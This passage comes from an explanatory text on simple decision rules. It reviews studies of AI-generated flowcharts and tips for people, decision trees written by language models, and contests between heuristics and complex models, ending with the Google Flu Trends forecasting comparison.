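2. Describe every recorded action with true-or-false statements, such as whether the uncovered step was the highest one still hidden. The researchers wrote a grammar that generated 14,206 statements.
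3. Group similar actions into clusters.
4. Search for a short formula, built from these statements with "and", "or" and "not", that accounts for the recorded actions.
5. Play the game with the formula. Accept it if it earns at least about 70% of what the policy earns. Otherwise, discard the cluster that is hardest to describe and return to step 4.

AI-Interpret works because it discards clusters. In the version with equal variation at every step, an older method that had to account for all 64 runs failed in all ten attempts, while AI-Interpret succeeded every time. The drawback is that the formula may not cover the policy's more unusual actions.

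The researchers still translated the formulas into questions by hand and adjusted the wording after pilot tests. In the game with large last steps, a player following the finished flowchart uncovers last steps until a 48 appears. With six last steps to check, she finds a 48 in 82% of rounds and needs 3.3 lookups on average.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested the flowcharts on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person played ten rounds, with or without a flowchart. The table gives the results without a flowchart first, then with one. "Agreement" is the share of a player's lookups that fit the flowchart, with a deduction for stopping too early.

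| Where the values vary most | People | Median agreement | Mean score | Score if followed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 157 | 46.6% → 74.1% | 28.4 → 34.5 | 39.2 |
| First step | 146 | 44.7% → 65.7% | 22.8 → 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Equally at every step | 119 | 33.5% → 54.0% | 4.2 → 6.0 | 7.0 |

Based on the reported test statistics, a randomly chosen player with the flowchart had a 66% chance of outscoring one without it when the last steps mattered most, and a 69% chance when all steps varied equally. When the first steps mattered most, the chance was 55%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that people tend to look at the nearest rewards first anyway, which is the right strategy in that version.

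Players with a flowchart lost points because the flowchart simplifies the policy and because they didn't follow it exactly. When the last steps mattered most, they lost only 0.8 points to the simplification but another 4.7 by departing from the flowchart. When all steps varied equally, they lost 2.3 points to the simplification and 1.1 by departing from the flowchart. In the first case, a designer should make the rule easier to follow. In the second, a somewhat more complex rule may be worth trying, if people can still use it.

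The experiments don't show whether people would choose to follow a flowchart. The researchers told players who had one to follow it and paid them a bonus for doing so, while the other players earned a bonus for their score. People also needed long training to use the third flowchart. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, and the researchers excluded 30 of the 149 participants because they needed four or more attempts at a quiz.

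A fourth experiment, with 440 people, compared flowcharts with feedback. After each round, players without a flowchart learned whether their first move had been the best one, and had to wait if it had not. Across the three versions, the median score was 20.1 with flowcharts and 14.3 with feedback, though flowcharts again made no clear difference in the version where first steps mattered most. The feedback was a fairly weak alternative, because it showed players which way they should have gone but not what they should have looked up.

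### From a flowchart to written instructions

These flowcharts are awkward to use. A player has to think of a step to uncover, then answer questions about it until she reaches "Click it" or "Don't click it". If she reaches "Don't click it", she has to think of another step. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) expected people to do better with instructions that list what to do in order.

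They first tested this on 42 people with instructions they had written themselves. To keep participants from using their own strategies, they replaced the properties of each step with colours and asked people only to click as directed. Agreement averaged 85% with the instructions and 69% with the flowchart, and a round took 21 seconds with the instructions and 32 with the flowchart.

Becker and colleagues then automated writing the instructions. Their program takes the formula from AI-Interpret and uses the recorded runs to work out the order in which its parts apply. It looks for a condition that marks the end of each part, which becomes an "until" clause, and removes unnecessary statements. Finally, it uses a dictionary to replace the abstract terms with words from the task. For a road trip, the instructions begin "Look up the prices of the most distant hotels". The reader should continue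 until she has checked them all or found the lowest possible price.

These instructions contain two of the building blocks, a search rule and a stopping rule. They leave out the decision rule, presumably because it is obvious that a cheaper hotel is better. People again had to choose the wording for the dictionary, and they picked the wording that pilot participants followed most often.

The main experiment had 109 participants, 55 of whom received the instructions. Everyone did eight rounds of two tasks:

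- In the road-trip task, they planned a route to a city with an airport and paid $10 for each hotel price they looked up. Hotels along the way cost $30 to $45. Those in airport cities cost $260 to $380, except for one at $20.
- In the mortgage task, they chose among three mortgages after uncovering up to three interest rates. Each mortgage had one rate for the first year, one for the next five years and one for the 25 years after that.

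This time, participants could ignore the advice, and both groups earned bonuses for good results. People with the instructions chose the cheapest mortgage in 81% of rounds, compared with 47% for those without them. In the road-trip task, they had $276 left from a $500 budget, compared with $237 for those without the instructions. A randomly chosen person with the instructions did better than one without them 78% of the time on mortgages and 66% on road trips. Even with the instructions in view, agreement with the recommended strategy on road trips averaged only 50%, compared with 28% without them.

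That is a large improvement for two sentences of advice, but the mortgage task suited the advice well. The mortgage with falling rates was always the cheapest, so checking the long-term rate was enough to identify it. A real borrower who may sell the house after five years should not start with the rates for 2028 to 2052. The system found a good strategy for the researchers' model of the task, but it could not detect when a particular borrower's situation differed from that model.

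The experiment also had no group that received advice from a human expert, who might well have written "check the long-term rates first" without machine learning. It therefore shows that the advice helped, but not that finding it required an AI system. The case for automation is stronger when the good strategy is hard to guess, as in the monkey game with equal variation. Becker and colleagues leave open whether participants understood why the advice worked or simply obeyed it.

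### One tip at a time

People who already do a job may not need a complete procedure. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2026) looks for a single tip that would improve what workers already do. Its algorithm compares records of people's decisions with a trained policy's decisions and picks the tip that would do most to close the gap.

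Randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk tested the algorithm's tip. Participants ran a virtual kitchen, assigning the tasks in each burger order to virtual workers. Some had a full staff, and others had to cope with a sudden shortage. Participants who received the tip performed better. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), explains that such tips can be simple and still hard for people to discover. When one decision affects many later ones, a worker can't easily tell which decision caused a delay.

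The best tip may be about a less important practice if most workers already follow the most important one. Suppose 90% of workers already follow a practice worth 10 points, and nobody follows another worth 4. If half of those who hear a tip act on it, a tip about the first practice raises the average score by 0.5 points, and a tip about the second raises it by 2. A tip chosen from beginners' records may therefore be useless to experienced staff, and the designer should look for a new tip once most workers have learned the old one.

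A tip is easier to follow than a flowchart but harder to evaluate. A flowchart is a complete rule, so a computer can apply it to a thousand past cases and count the errors. A tip leaves most decisions to the worker, so the only way to find out whether it helps is to test it with people.

### Decision trees written by language models

A language model can write a decision tree without seeing any data. In *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2025) gave four models the names of the cues, the outcome to predict and one example tree from another field. They asked for trees at most two questions deep and tested them on 15 small data sets. For comparison, they used an exact search to fit equally shallow trees to two thirds of each data set.

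The trees the models wrote without data had a median balanced accuracy 12 to 19 percentage points below that of the fitted trees, depending on the model. However, they were better on four of the 15 data sets, by up to 19 points.

Two of the 15 data sets, one on recovery from knee-ligament injuries and one on recovery from other injuries to muscles and bones, were private, so the models can't have seen them in training. On both, at least one language model beat the fitted trees. On the knee data, GPT-4o's trees also had a balanced accuracy 19 points higher than AutoGluon's, a program that automatically combines complex models. Memorisation can't explain these results. Knauer and colleagues found signs that at least one model knew or had partly memorised many of the public data sets, yet the language models lost to the fitted trees on most of those.

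A likely reason is that the public data sets favoured fitted trees, since Knauer and colleagues had included only data sets whose training cases a shallow tree could fit well. In the injury data the cues predicted recovery poorly, so a tree fitted to a few patients picked up a lot of noise, and general medical knowledge was more useful.

Models can also get a direction wrong. On votes in the US Congress, one model's trees scored 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so reversing every answer would have made them much better. A designer can catch such an error by reading the tree or checking a few known cases. A fuller description of the task also helps, and on bankruptcy data it improved the scores of three of the four models.

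If some data are available, the model can use them too. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) let GPT-5 build trees step by step. It could look at a tree, cut off a branch, inspect the cases that reached a given question, and attach a new branch. After each change, it could check the tree's accuracy on cases set aside for testing. Building a tree took three to ten minutes and cost at most $0.30.

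On 16 of 17 data sets with up to 2,500 cases, GPT-5's trees predicted new cases better than CART, a standard greedy method whose settings the researchers had tuned. On the other data set, they were 0.1% worse. Complex models were still better on most of the data sets. The table shows the average area under the curve (AUC) for the eight yes-or-no tasks. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

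| Method | Average AUC on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Tuned CART tree | 0.778 |
| Tree built by GPT-5 | 0.793 |
| TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables | 0.844 |

GPT-5 therefore closed a little under a quarter of the gap between an ordinary tree and the complex model. Its tree for predicting the noise of aircraft wings had almost three times TabPFN's error, but its tree for predicting insurance costs had a smaller error than any of the three complex models in the comparison.

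The advantage over CART depended on which language model built the trees. On the wing data, four other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, produced trees that were worse than tuned CART's. When Yakushev and colleagues withheld the description of the task, the results got clearly worse on only one of three data sets, so much of the gain may come from repeated trial and error rather than from GPT-5's knowledge of the subject.

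Newer language models may well write better trees than these did, but their trees will still have the limits of any single tree. The method didn't keep the trees short, so a designer who wants a rule for use at a bedside has to ask for a short one. Yakushev and colleagues suggest reading the model's written reasoning to check for bias, but warn that this reasoning doesn't always include what influenced the model. People can test and use the finished tree without relying on that reasoning.

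### Systems that use heuristics themselves

Another idea is to have the AI system reason as skilled people do. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (2026), Kopka and Feufel took two strategies from naturalistic decision-making, the study of how experts decide in real situations. In one prompt, they told the model to recall a typical case, imagine acting on it and revise the plan if it would fail. In another, they told it to form an interpretation and look for facts that don't fit. In a plain prompt, they asked only for the answer.

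Ten ChatGPT models read real patients' descriptions of their symptoms and recommended emergency care, an ordinary doctor's appointment or self-care. They answered 45 cases ten times with each prompt. Accuracy was 63.3% with the plain prompt, 67.6% with the typical-case prompt and 66.7% with the interpretation prompt.

As a baseline for these figures, a rule that always recommended an ordinary appointment would also score 66.7%, because that was the right answer in 30 of the 45 cases. But it would miss both emergencies, which the models nearly always identified, and it would never recommend self-care. The prompts helped most with self-care, where accuracy rose from 13% to 30% and 25%. The newest models in the study, two versions of GPT-5.2, did not improve and almost never recommended self-care with any prompt.

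Kopka and Feufel did not test a prompt that only asked for a written analysis, so part of the gain may come from writing any analysis. They argue against this explanation because models that already reason before answering also improved. Even so, their prompting doesn't give the patient a rule. She receives a recommendation and a plausible account of typical cases, but she can't carry out the procedure herself or check that the model followed it.

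Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, built the heuristic into the program instead. Their agent helps in a simulated home with 66 objects and has to work out what a person means by "the fruit" or just "it". It does this in three steps:

1. Rule out objects that can't be meant, such as one that can't be switched on when the request is to switch something on.
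2. Score the remaining objects on how well they fit the previous request, how recently they came up, and how well they match the user's habits.
3. Add the three scores with weights. Choose the top object if its lead is large enough, and otherwise ask.

Fu and Sridharan based the requests on the routines of five people. When the agent could not ask for clarification, it chose the right object for 62.7% of 3,000 ambiguous requests. GPT-5.1, given the same history and shortlist of possible objects, was right for 35.9%. For requests that called the object "it", the hardest kind, the figures were 54.7% and 22.9%.

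The improvement came from how the program represented users' habits rather than from the weighted sum itself. With only the first two scores, the agent was right 26.4% of the time, less often than GPT-5.1. Adding habits recorded object by object didn't help. Accuracy rose to 46.8% when the program described objects by shared properties, which let it infer that someone who often asks for a cup would probably also want a mug, and to 62.7% when it learned what each user tends to ask for next. The exact weights hardly mattered. Preparing the cues required a library of 2,508 combinations of properties, so a user could check the final sum of three numbers but not where the habit score came from.

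### When the rule and the model disagree

A rule with 90% fidelity gives the same answer as its complex model in 90% of cases, so it misdescribes the model in at least one case in ten. It also misdescribes the model in any case where it reaches the same answer for a different reason.

The misdescribed cases may be concentrated in one group of patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients have an unusual condition, a rule could agree with the model for only 27% of them and 97% of the other patients, and still have 90% fidelity. Methods that discard whatever is hard to describe, such as AI-Interpret, are especially likely to produce this pattern.

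Cynthia Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use a simple model instead of a complex one with an explanation attached. An explanation that always matched the complex model would make that model unnecessary, and if the explanation sometimes fails to match, a doctor can't be sure in any given case that she is reading the real reason. Rudin believes a simple model can usually be about as accurate on noisy data in tables, and when it is, the doctor gains nothing by accepting that uncertainty.

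Whether a rule is about as accurate as the complex model has to be checked for each task, because fidelity measures only how often the two agree. If the model is right for 880 of 1,000 patients and the rule disagrees with it on 100, the rule could be right for anywhere from 780 to 980. Suppose the model is right in 70 of the 100 disagreements and the rule in 30. The rule then gets 840 patients right, so replacing the model with it adds 40 errors per 1,000 patients. A hospital may reasonably decide that a better explanation doesn't justify those extra errors.

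Doctors could instead use the rule while the model runs in the background and flags disagreements. For the 900 patients who aren't flagged, the doctor's own reasoning leads to the model's answer. For the 100 who are, she could always side with the model, which would bring the total back to 880 correct answers. To do better, she would have to pick the right side in more than 70 of the 100 cases. The rule can't help her choose, because these are the cases in which it fails to describe the model. She would need other evidence, such as a second look at the scan.

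Rudin's objection has less force against flowcharts and tips that people carry out themselves, because researchers use the complex policy only to find the rule and don't have to present the rule as an explanation of it. Keeping the policy is still useful for measuring how much performance is lost by simplifying. Skirzyński and colleagues found that their third flowchart raised scores from 4.2 to 6.0, but they needed the policy to work out that a perfect player could have reached 9.3.

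## Comparing the rule's accuracy with stronger models

Comparing the rule with a strong model is just as useful when the rule comes from past cases, because it shows how many correct answers the designer gives up for a rule that people can follow. Gigerenzer (2016), in *Taking Heuristics Seriously*, says such a test should measure predictions instead of the fit to past data, and should compare a model with competing models instead of with chance. A test that meets both conditions can still favour one of the models.

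### How to run a fair comparison

1. Hold back whole cases. If the rule compares pairs, splitting the list of pairs isn't enough. With 83 cities, Berlin appears in 82 pairs, and a model trained on some of them already knows something about Berlin when it meets the others. Split the cities first, then form pairs within each half.
2. Repeat the test with many random splits and average the results. This evens out lucky splits, but it doesn't add data. A thousand splits of 60 patients still describe only 60 patients.
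3. Train on several sample sizes, because the order of the methods can reverse as data accumulate.
4. Tune every model, using only the training cases. Give the rivals numeric cues in their original form, even if the simple rule splits them into yes and no.
5. Decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and set every model's cutoff for that ratio.
6. Include two easy baselines: always giving the most common answer, and using the best single cue.

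Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes many test cases. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of cases, and one of them is one percentage point more accurate overall. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the difference is also one point, so the better model could easily score lower. Halving the standard error takes about 4,000 cases.

### Contests with pairs of options

Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published the best-known comparison in 1999. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe its 20 data sets, which had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The outcomes included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. Each method learned from half of the objects and then compared pairs from the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the average results, including those for Minimalist, a rule that works like take-the-best but checks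 the cues in random order.

| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on training pairs | Correct on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression lost nine percentage points of accuracy between the training pairs and the new ones, while take-the-best lost four. But this was a weak version of regression. It had only five or six objects to learn from in the smallest data set, and there was no limit on the size of its weights. The comparison also reduced numeric cues to two values by splitting them at the median, which lowered the weighted rule's accuracy in Şimşek's data sets. Parpart and colleagues later tested regression with a suitable prior on the same 20 data sets, and it was more accurate than tallying on all of them.

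More sophisticated models were already more accurate than take-the-best at the time. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that take-the-best came within three points of a Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another and took days to compute. They reasonably count this as a success for a rule that uses two or three cues. They also compared ways of ordering the cues for the German cities. The order that best fitted half of the cities predicted the other half less accurately than simply ranking the cues by validity.

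Chater and three co-authors (2003) compared take-the-best on the city task with common models from psychology and computer science: a small neural network, two models that compare a new case with stored examples, and the decision-tree method C4.5. Take-the-best was more accurate than all of them when training data were scarce and nearly level with them when data were plentiful. Chater and his co-authors conclude that the task is poor at telling methods apart. They also mention simulations by Persson and Juslin in which ridge regression and another example-based model beat take-the-best on small samples.

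The contest tested each model on all 6,806 ordered pairs of cities, including the pairs that model had learned from. One example-based model's main setting was also chosen by its score on this test. Both choices help models that memorise examples, so the design probably doesn't explain take-the-best's good result when trained on little data.

Şimşek and Buckmann ran a much larger comparison on their 63 data sets, which had 13 to 601 objects each. The table shows the average results when each method learned from half of the objects.

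| Method | Accuracy on new pairs | Wrong choices per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.747 | 253 |
| CART decision tree | 0.746 | 254 |
| Take-the-best | 0.743 | 257 |
| Best single cue | 0.734 | 266 |
| Tallying | 0.725 | 275 |

The most surprising result is that a person who knew only which single cue to look at would make just 13 more mistakes per 1,000 pairs than the regression.

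With only a few training pairs, tallying generally moves from last place to first. The average learning curve behind that result needs careful reading, though, because it covers all 63 data sets after one pair but only 34 after 20 and 11 after 100. Şimşek and Buckmann never used an object twice, so small data sets soon ran out of objects.

A conference reviewer objected that a logistic regression without interactions and a CART tree with default settings were not strong competitors. Şimşek and Buckmann replied that CART's pruning adapts its trees to each data set, and they reported an extra test against a tuned support vector machine, a method that looks for the widest gap between two classes. On average across the 63 data sets, tallying was ahead of the support vector machine with seven or fewer training examples and then fell behind. Take-the-best was level or slightly behind at most sample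 sizes. However, the support vector machine beat the heuristics at every sample size on some data sets, and the heuristics were consistently better on others, so a designer can't tell from these averages which method would do better on her own data.

### Contests with single cases

Phillips and colleagues tested fast-and-frugal trees on ten public data sets with 68 to 17,895 cases. They trained each method on a random half of the cases, tested it on the other half and repeated this 100 times. Trees built with the ifan algorithm had an average balanced accuracy of 0.83, the same as regularised logistic regression, which penalises large weights, and random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees grown on different random samples. Ordinary logistic regression scored 0.82 and CART 0.80. The fast-and-frugal trees used only 1.76 cues per case on average.

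Support vector machines had the best average, 0.86, but they crashed on two of the data sets. The fast-and-frugal trees averaged 0.85 on the other eight, so the gap on those eight was about 0.01. The results for five of the ten data sets show how much the averages leave out.

| Data set | Cases | Share positive | Fast-and-frugal tree | Regularised regression | Random forest | Support vector machine |
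|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast proteins | 1,484 | 16% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Contraception | 1,473 | 35% | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 46% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 61% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Room occupancy | 17,895 | 21% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

On room occupancy, the tree's average error rate was 4%, compared with 1% for the competing models, so it made four times as many errors even though its accuracy was only three percentage points lower.

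The tree's two wins may come partly from the scoring. All the rivals ran on default settings, under which a model that estimates probabilities normally classifies a case as positive only above 50%. The best cutoff for balanced accuracy is the share of positive cases, which is 16% for the yeast proteins. If a model correctly gave a protein a 30% probability, it would still classify the protein as negative by default, which would lower its score. The ifan algorithm, by contrast, chooses the tree's thresholds and exits to maximise balanced accuracy. Lowering the rivals' cutoffs is easy and might have reversed both results.

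Ordinary logistic regression was at a further disadvantage because the software could not make predictions when the test half contained a category that was absent from the training half. In those simulations, Phillips and colleagues had the model classify every case as negative.

The method for building a tree can affect accuracy more than the choice between a tree and a random forest. In the same simulations, the older methods Max and Zig-Zag scored only 0.64 and 0.75, although their trees used more cues.

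Phillips and colleagues also say that fast-and-frugal trees should be less accurate than stronger models on tasks with many weak cues of similar weight. Suppose there are ten independent cues, each right 60% of the time, and the two classes are equally common. Tallying all ten gives the right answer in 73% of cases. No rule that uses only four of these cues can exceed 65%, so even the best four-question tree would make about 85 more errors per 1,000 cases than tallying.

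The broadest comparison comes from *Classification in the Wild*. *Decoding human behavior with big data?* (Katsikopoulos and Canellas, 2022) summarises its results on 64 classification tasks, with a median of 904 cases and 19 cues. Fast-and-frugal trees and tallying both had an average error of 20.9%, compared with 20.4% for CART. CART tended to do better on easy tasks, where errors were rare, and the simple rules on hard ones. This pattern fits the earlier account of noise, but CART was the only complex method in this comparison, and it is a modest benchmark because it builds only a single decision tree.

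Katsikopoulos and Canellas also describe the 2016 US presidential election, for which Nate Silver's statistical model gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning while Lichtman's 13 keys predicted a win for Donald Trump. One election is very weak evidence about either method, since Silver's model still gave Trump a 28.6% chance. The keys were also meant to forecast the popular vote, which Trump lost. In 2024 they predicted a win for Kamala Harris, who lost the election.

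### The hiatus rule for customers

Companies that send out catalogues want to know which past customers will buy again. Since the 1910s, managers have used the hiatus rule, which classifies a customer as inactive if she hasn't bought for a fixed time, such as nine months. Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared this rule with the Pareto/NBD model, which estimates how often customers buy and how likely they are to have left for good. Gigerenzer reports that the rule was right for 77% of an airline's customers and the model for 74%. For a clothing retailer the figures were 83% and 75%, and for an online CD shop the two were equally accurate.

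The share of correct answers can be misleading. If only 20% of customers return, a company that predicts no one will return is right 80% of the time. Florian Artinger and three colleagues avoided this problem by using balanced accuracy in a larger test, published in the proceedings of the American Marketing Association's *2018 AMA Winter Academic Conference*. They collected 60 data sets, 24 of them from retail. The others covered events such as hospital stays, droughts, terrorist attacks and sports championships. Each method learned from the first half of the period and predicted which customers, patients or teams would be active in the second half.

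The competing models were two versions of the Pareto/NBD approach, logistic regression and random forests, with up to ten cues. The hiatus rule had the highest average accuracy, but it was the best method in only 60% of the data sets. It did badly on the Eurovision Song Contest, where the time since a country's last win is a poor predictor of its next one. Most of the reported results use a 50% cutoff for the competing models, but Artinger and colleagues say that better cutoffs did not change the overall result.

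The size of the data set had no detectable effect on the rule's advantage, so variance from small samples can't be the main explanation. The advantage depended on how much the other cues added to recency, the time since the last event. Recency was the random forest's most important cue in 42 of the 60 data sets. A designer can check this on her own data by training the same model twice, once with recency alone and once with all the cues. If the second version is hardly better, she has a good case for the one-cue rule.

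### Tabular foundation models

None of these contests included tabular foundation models, which have since become the strongest competitors to heuristics on small tables. The best-known, TabPFN, is trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. A user then gives it past cases, and it predicts new ones. Heuristics did best in the old contests when data were scarce and the competing models were poorly tuned, and TabPFN is designed to work with little data and little or no tuning.

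No published study seems to compare TabPFN with take-the-best, tallying or fast-and-frugal trees, so the evidence is indirect. For example, in the test by Yakushev and colleagues, TabPFN's average AUC was almost seven points higher than that of tuned CART trees. The simple rules were about level with CART in the older comparisons, so TabPFN would probably beat them too.

The size of that gap doesn't carry over to yes-or-no advice, however, because AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and a short tree sorts them into only a few groups. In the earlier example with 200 ill patients and three cues, the points score has an AUC of 0.91, while the tree "A, or both B and C", used as a yes or no, has 0.83. If the doctor also uses the score only for a yes or no, its best balanced accuracy is 0.845, and its lead shrinks from eight points to one and a half. CART trees give a probability at each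 endpoint, so AUC penalizes them less, but part of TabPFN's lead may still disappear when the advice is a yes or no.

Training on artificial tables also gives TabPFN a prior about what real tables look like, which it combines with the user's data. Even Parpart and colleagues' far simpler model beat tallying on small samples by combining a prior with data.

Heuristics could still predict better than stronger models when past cases are few and people know something that isn't in the data. A model given only columns of numbers has to learn from them whether each cue raises or lowers the prediction, while a doctor building a tally often knows this already. GPT-4o's trees for Knauer and colleagues' knee-injury patients had a similar advantage, but that was only one data set, and the trees weren't compared with TabPFN.

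The old results show that simple rules came close to the standard methods of their time, but those results no longer justify assuming that a simple rule will match the best available model on a small table. A designer who has past cases can run TabPFN on them in a few minutes and use its held-out accuracy as the benchmark for the simple rule.

### What one or two points mean

A drop of one percentage point in accuracy means ten more wrong answers per 1,000 cases. On the 63 data sets, take-the-best gave four more wrong answers per 1,000 than logistic regression, and tallying gave 22 more.

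The same loss of balanced accuracy can mean different numbers of extra errors, depending on which kind increases. If 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, a loss of one percentage point could mean four more misses or 16 more false alarms. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the four misses do two and a half times as much harm as the 16 false alarms. A hospital with 10,000 such patients a year would miss 40 more illnesses or raise 160 more false alarms.

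The designer can then compare the extra errors with what the simple rule saves. On the heart-disease data, the fast-and-frugal trees were three percentage points less accurate than logistic regression, which is about 30 more errors per 1,000 patients. But the regression needs fluoroscopy for every patient, and the three-question tree avoids it for about 800 in 1,000, or roughly 27 fewer tests for each additional error.

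## Testing the rule when conditions change

Phillips and colleagues measured the heart-disease tree's errors on randomly chosen patients from the data set they used to build it. A hospital would use the tree on future patients, who may differ from those in the data set in ways nobody anticipated.

Decision theorists speak of risk when people know all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in roulette, and of uncertainty when they don't fully know either. Gigerenzer uses "uncertainty" for ill-defined situations that can change in unexpected ways. Randomly splitting the data into training and test cases can't show how well a rule works after such changes, because it makes the test cases resemble the training cases.

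Suppose a tree is right for 85% of the patients examined on a hospital's old scanner and 70% of those examined on its new one. If a fifth of the records come from the new scanner, testing the tree on a random split of the records gives an accuracy of 82%. But the hospital will use only the new scanner, so it should expect 70%. The designer can find this out in advance only by testing the tree on records from a later period or from a population not used to build it, such as another hospital's patients.

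### How Google Flu Trends worked

The best-known such test concerns influenza. Every Friday, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish the share of the previous week's doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends to estimate the current week's share from internet searches. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google's engineers went through 50 million search queries, selected 45 and combined them in a linear model. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008, where its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

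That test used a new period, but one much like the old one. Correlation is also a poor measure of accuracy. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, although every forecast is too low by 10.

Google's flu model, trained on data in which flu came in winter, underestimated swine flu when it spread in the spring and summer of 2009. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes the September 2009 update, which used data from the start of the pandemic and about 160 search queries. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new model overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50%. One likely reason is that news reports led healthy people to search for flu. Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014 and closed the service in 2015.

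### A forecast from one number

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a recency rule, which has no weights to estimate and predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the latest published share. If the CDC reports on Friday that the share was 2.1% last week, the forecast for this week is 2.1%.

The comparison covers March 18, 2007 to August 9, 2015, all the weeks for which Google's estimates exist. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points. The CDC keeps correcting its figures for weeks after first publishing them, so Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the analysis with the first-release figures, which were missing for some summer weeks.

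| Method | Error with final figures | Error with first-release figures |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Recency rule | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on the latest figure | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Always predicting 0% | 1.80 | 1.94 |

The recency rule had about half the error of Google Flu Trends, and it was closer in most weeks in all ten regions of the country. With first-release figures, its advantage was smaller, and the regression, which refits its two weights every week, did slightly better. Repeating the figure from the same week a year earlier gave an error of 0.73. The recency rule therefore succeeded partly because it used fresh data, not only because it was simple.

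### The commentaries and the reply

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published four commentaries on the article. Castle (2021) raises the most far-reaching objection in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, arguing that the recency rule did well because it adapts, and that complex models can adapt too.

Suppose the weekly share of flu visits varies at random around an average of 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the average then jumps to 5%. A model that has learned the old average will predict about 3 points too low every week until someone corrects it. The recency rule makes that error only in the first week, then predicts a figure near 5% the next week.

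The recency rule is less accurate when conditions are stable, because its forecast contains last week's random variation, which doubles its average squared error from 0.25 to 0.5. If correcting the other model after a jump takes five weeks, the recency rule avoids four weeks of a squared error of 9, or 36 in total. Its extra error in stable conditions takes 144 weeks to add up to 36, so the rule is better if such jumps happen more often than about once every three years.

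Most of the rules in AI advice don't adapt to recent data as the recency rule does. A fast-and-frugal tree with fixed questions and thresholds keeps classifying patients the same way, however many it has recently misclassified. It is more like Google Flu Trends than the recency rule, so the influenza result isn't evidence that trees cope well with change.

Castle adds that the recency rule can't forecast an epidemic growing exponentially. If cases double every week, its forecast is always half the true number. She also thinks that strict selection can keep big models from fitting noise. With 10,000 useless candidate variables, a significance threshold of 1 in 10,000 lets through only one on average. Katsikopoulos and colleagues answer that she gives no evidence that this works in practice, and that Google's model failed even though it cut 50 million queries to 45. Google's model doesn't quite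 test her proposal, though. Her threshold would still let through about 5,000 useless queries out of 50 million, so Google would have needed a much stricter one.

In *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor object that the article tests one time series against few competitors and gives single numbers without a range of uncertainty. The regional results partly answer the first point, although the data for all ten regions cover the same disease and years. Ben Taieb and Taylor recommend combining several models, and training one model on many regions at once so that it can learn how outbreaks typically develop.

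Moss's main objection in *Commentary on “Transparent modeling of influenza incidence”* is that a forecast one week ahead comes too late for officials to prepare. The rule gives even less warning, because its forecast appears on a Friday for a week that ends on Saturday. Officials may also need to compare what would happen with and without compulsory face masks, which they can't do by repeating the latest figure.

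Goodwin's *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (2022) is closest to the original article, since it says forecasters should justify choosing a complex method over a simple one.

In their *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues distinguish "out-of-sample" tests, which use random cases from the same population, from "out-of-population" tests, which use a new period or place. Only the second kind can contain a surprise like swine flu. They also accept that trends can help, and test forecasts of the form

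latest figure + *a* × (latest figure − figure before it)

If the last two figures were 2% and 3%, the recency rule (*a* = 0) predicts 3%. A "trend-recency" rule (*a* = 1) adds the same rise again and predicts 4%. With *a* = 0.44, the value that worked best on data from 2004 to 2007, the forecast is 3.44%. In the reply's results for 2007 to 2015, the average error was 0.20 points for the recency rule, 0.19 for trend-recency and 0.17 for *a* = 0.44. No value of *a* between 0 and 1 did more than slightly worse than the recency rule, so a forecaster who wants to use the trend doesn't need to estimate *a* precisely.

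### A stronger competitor than Google Flu Trends

A better model could have beaten the recency rule with the same kind of data. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) describes a model, ARGO, that combines search queries with past flu figures, including those from earlier seasons. ARGO re-estimates its weights each week from the previous two years of data and drops queries that add nothing, keeping 14 out of 100 on average.

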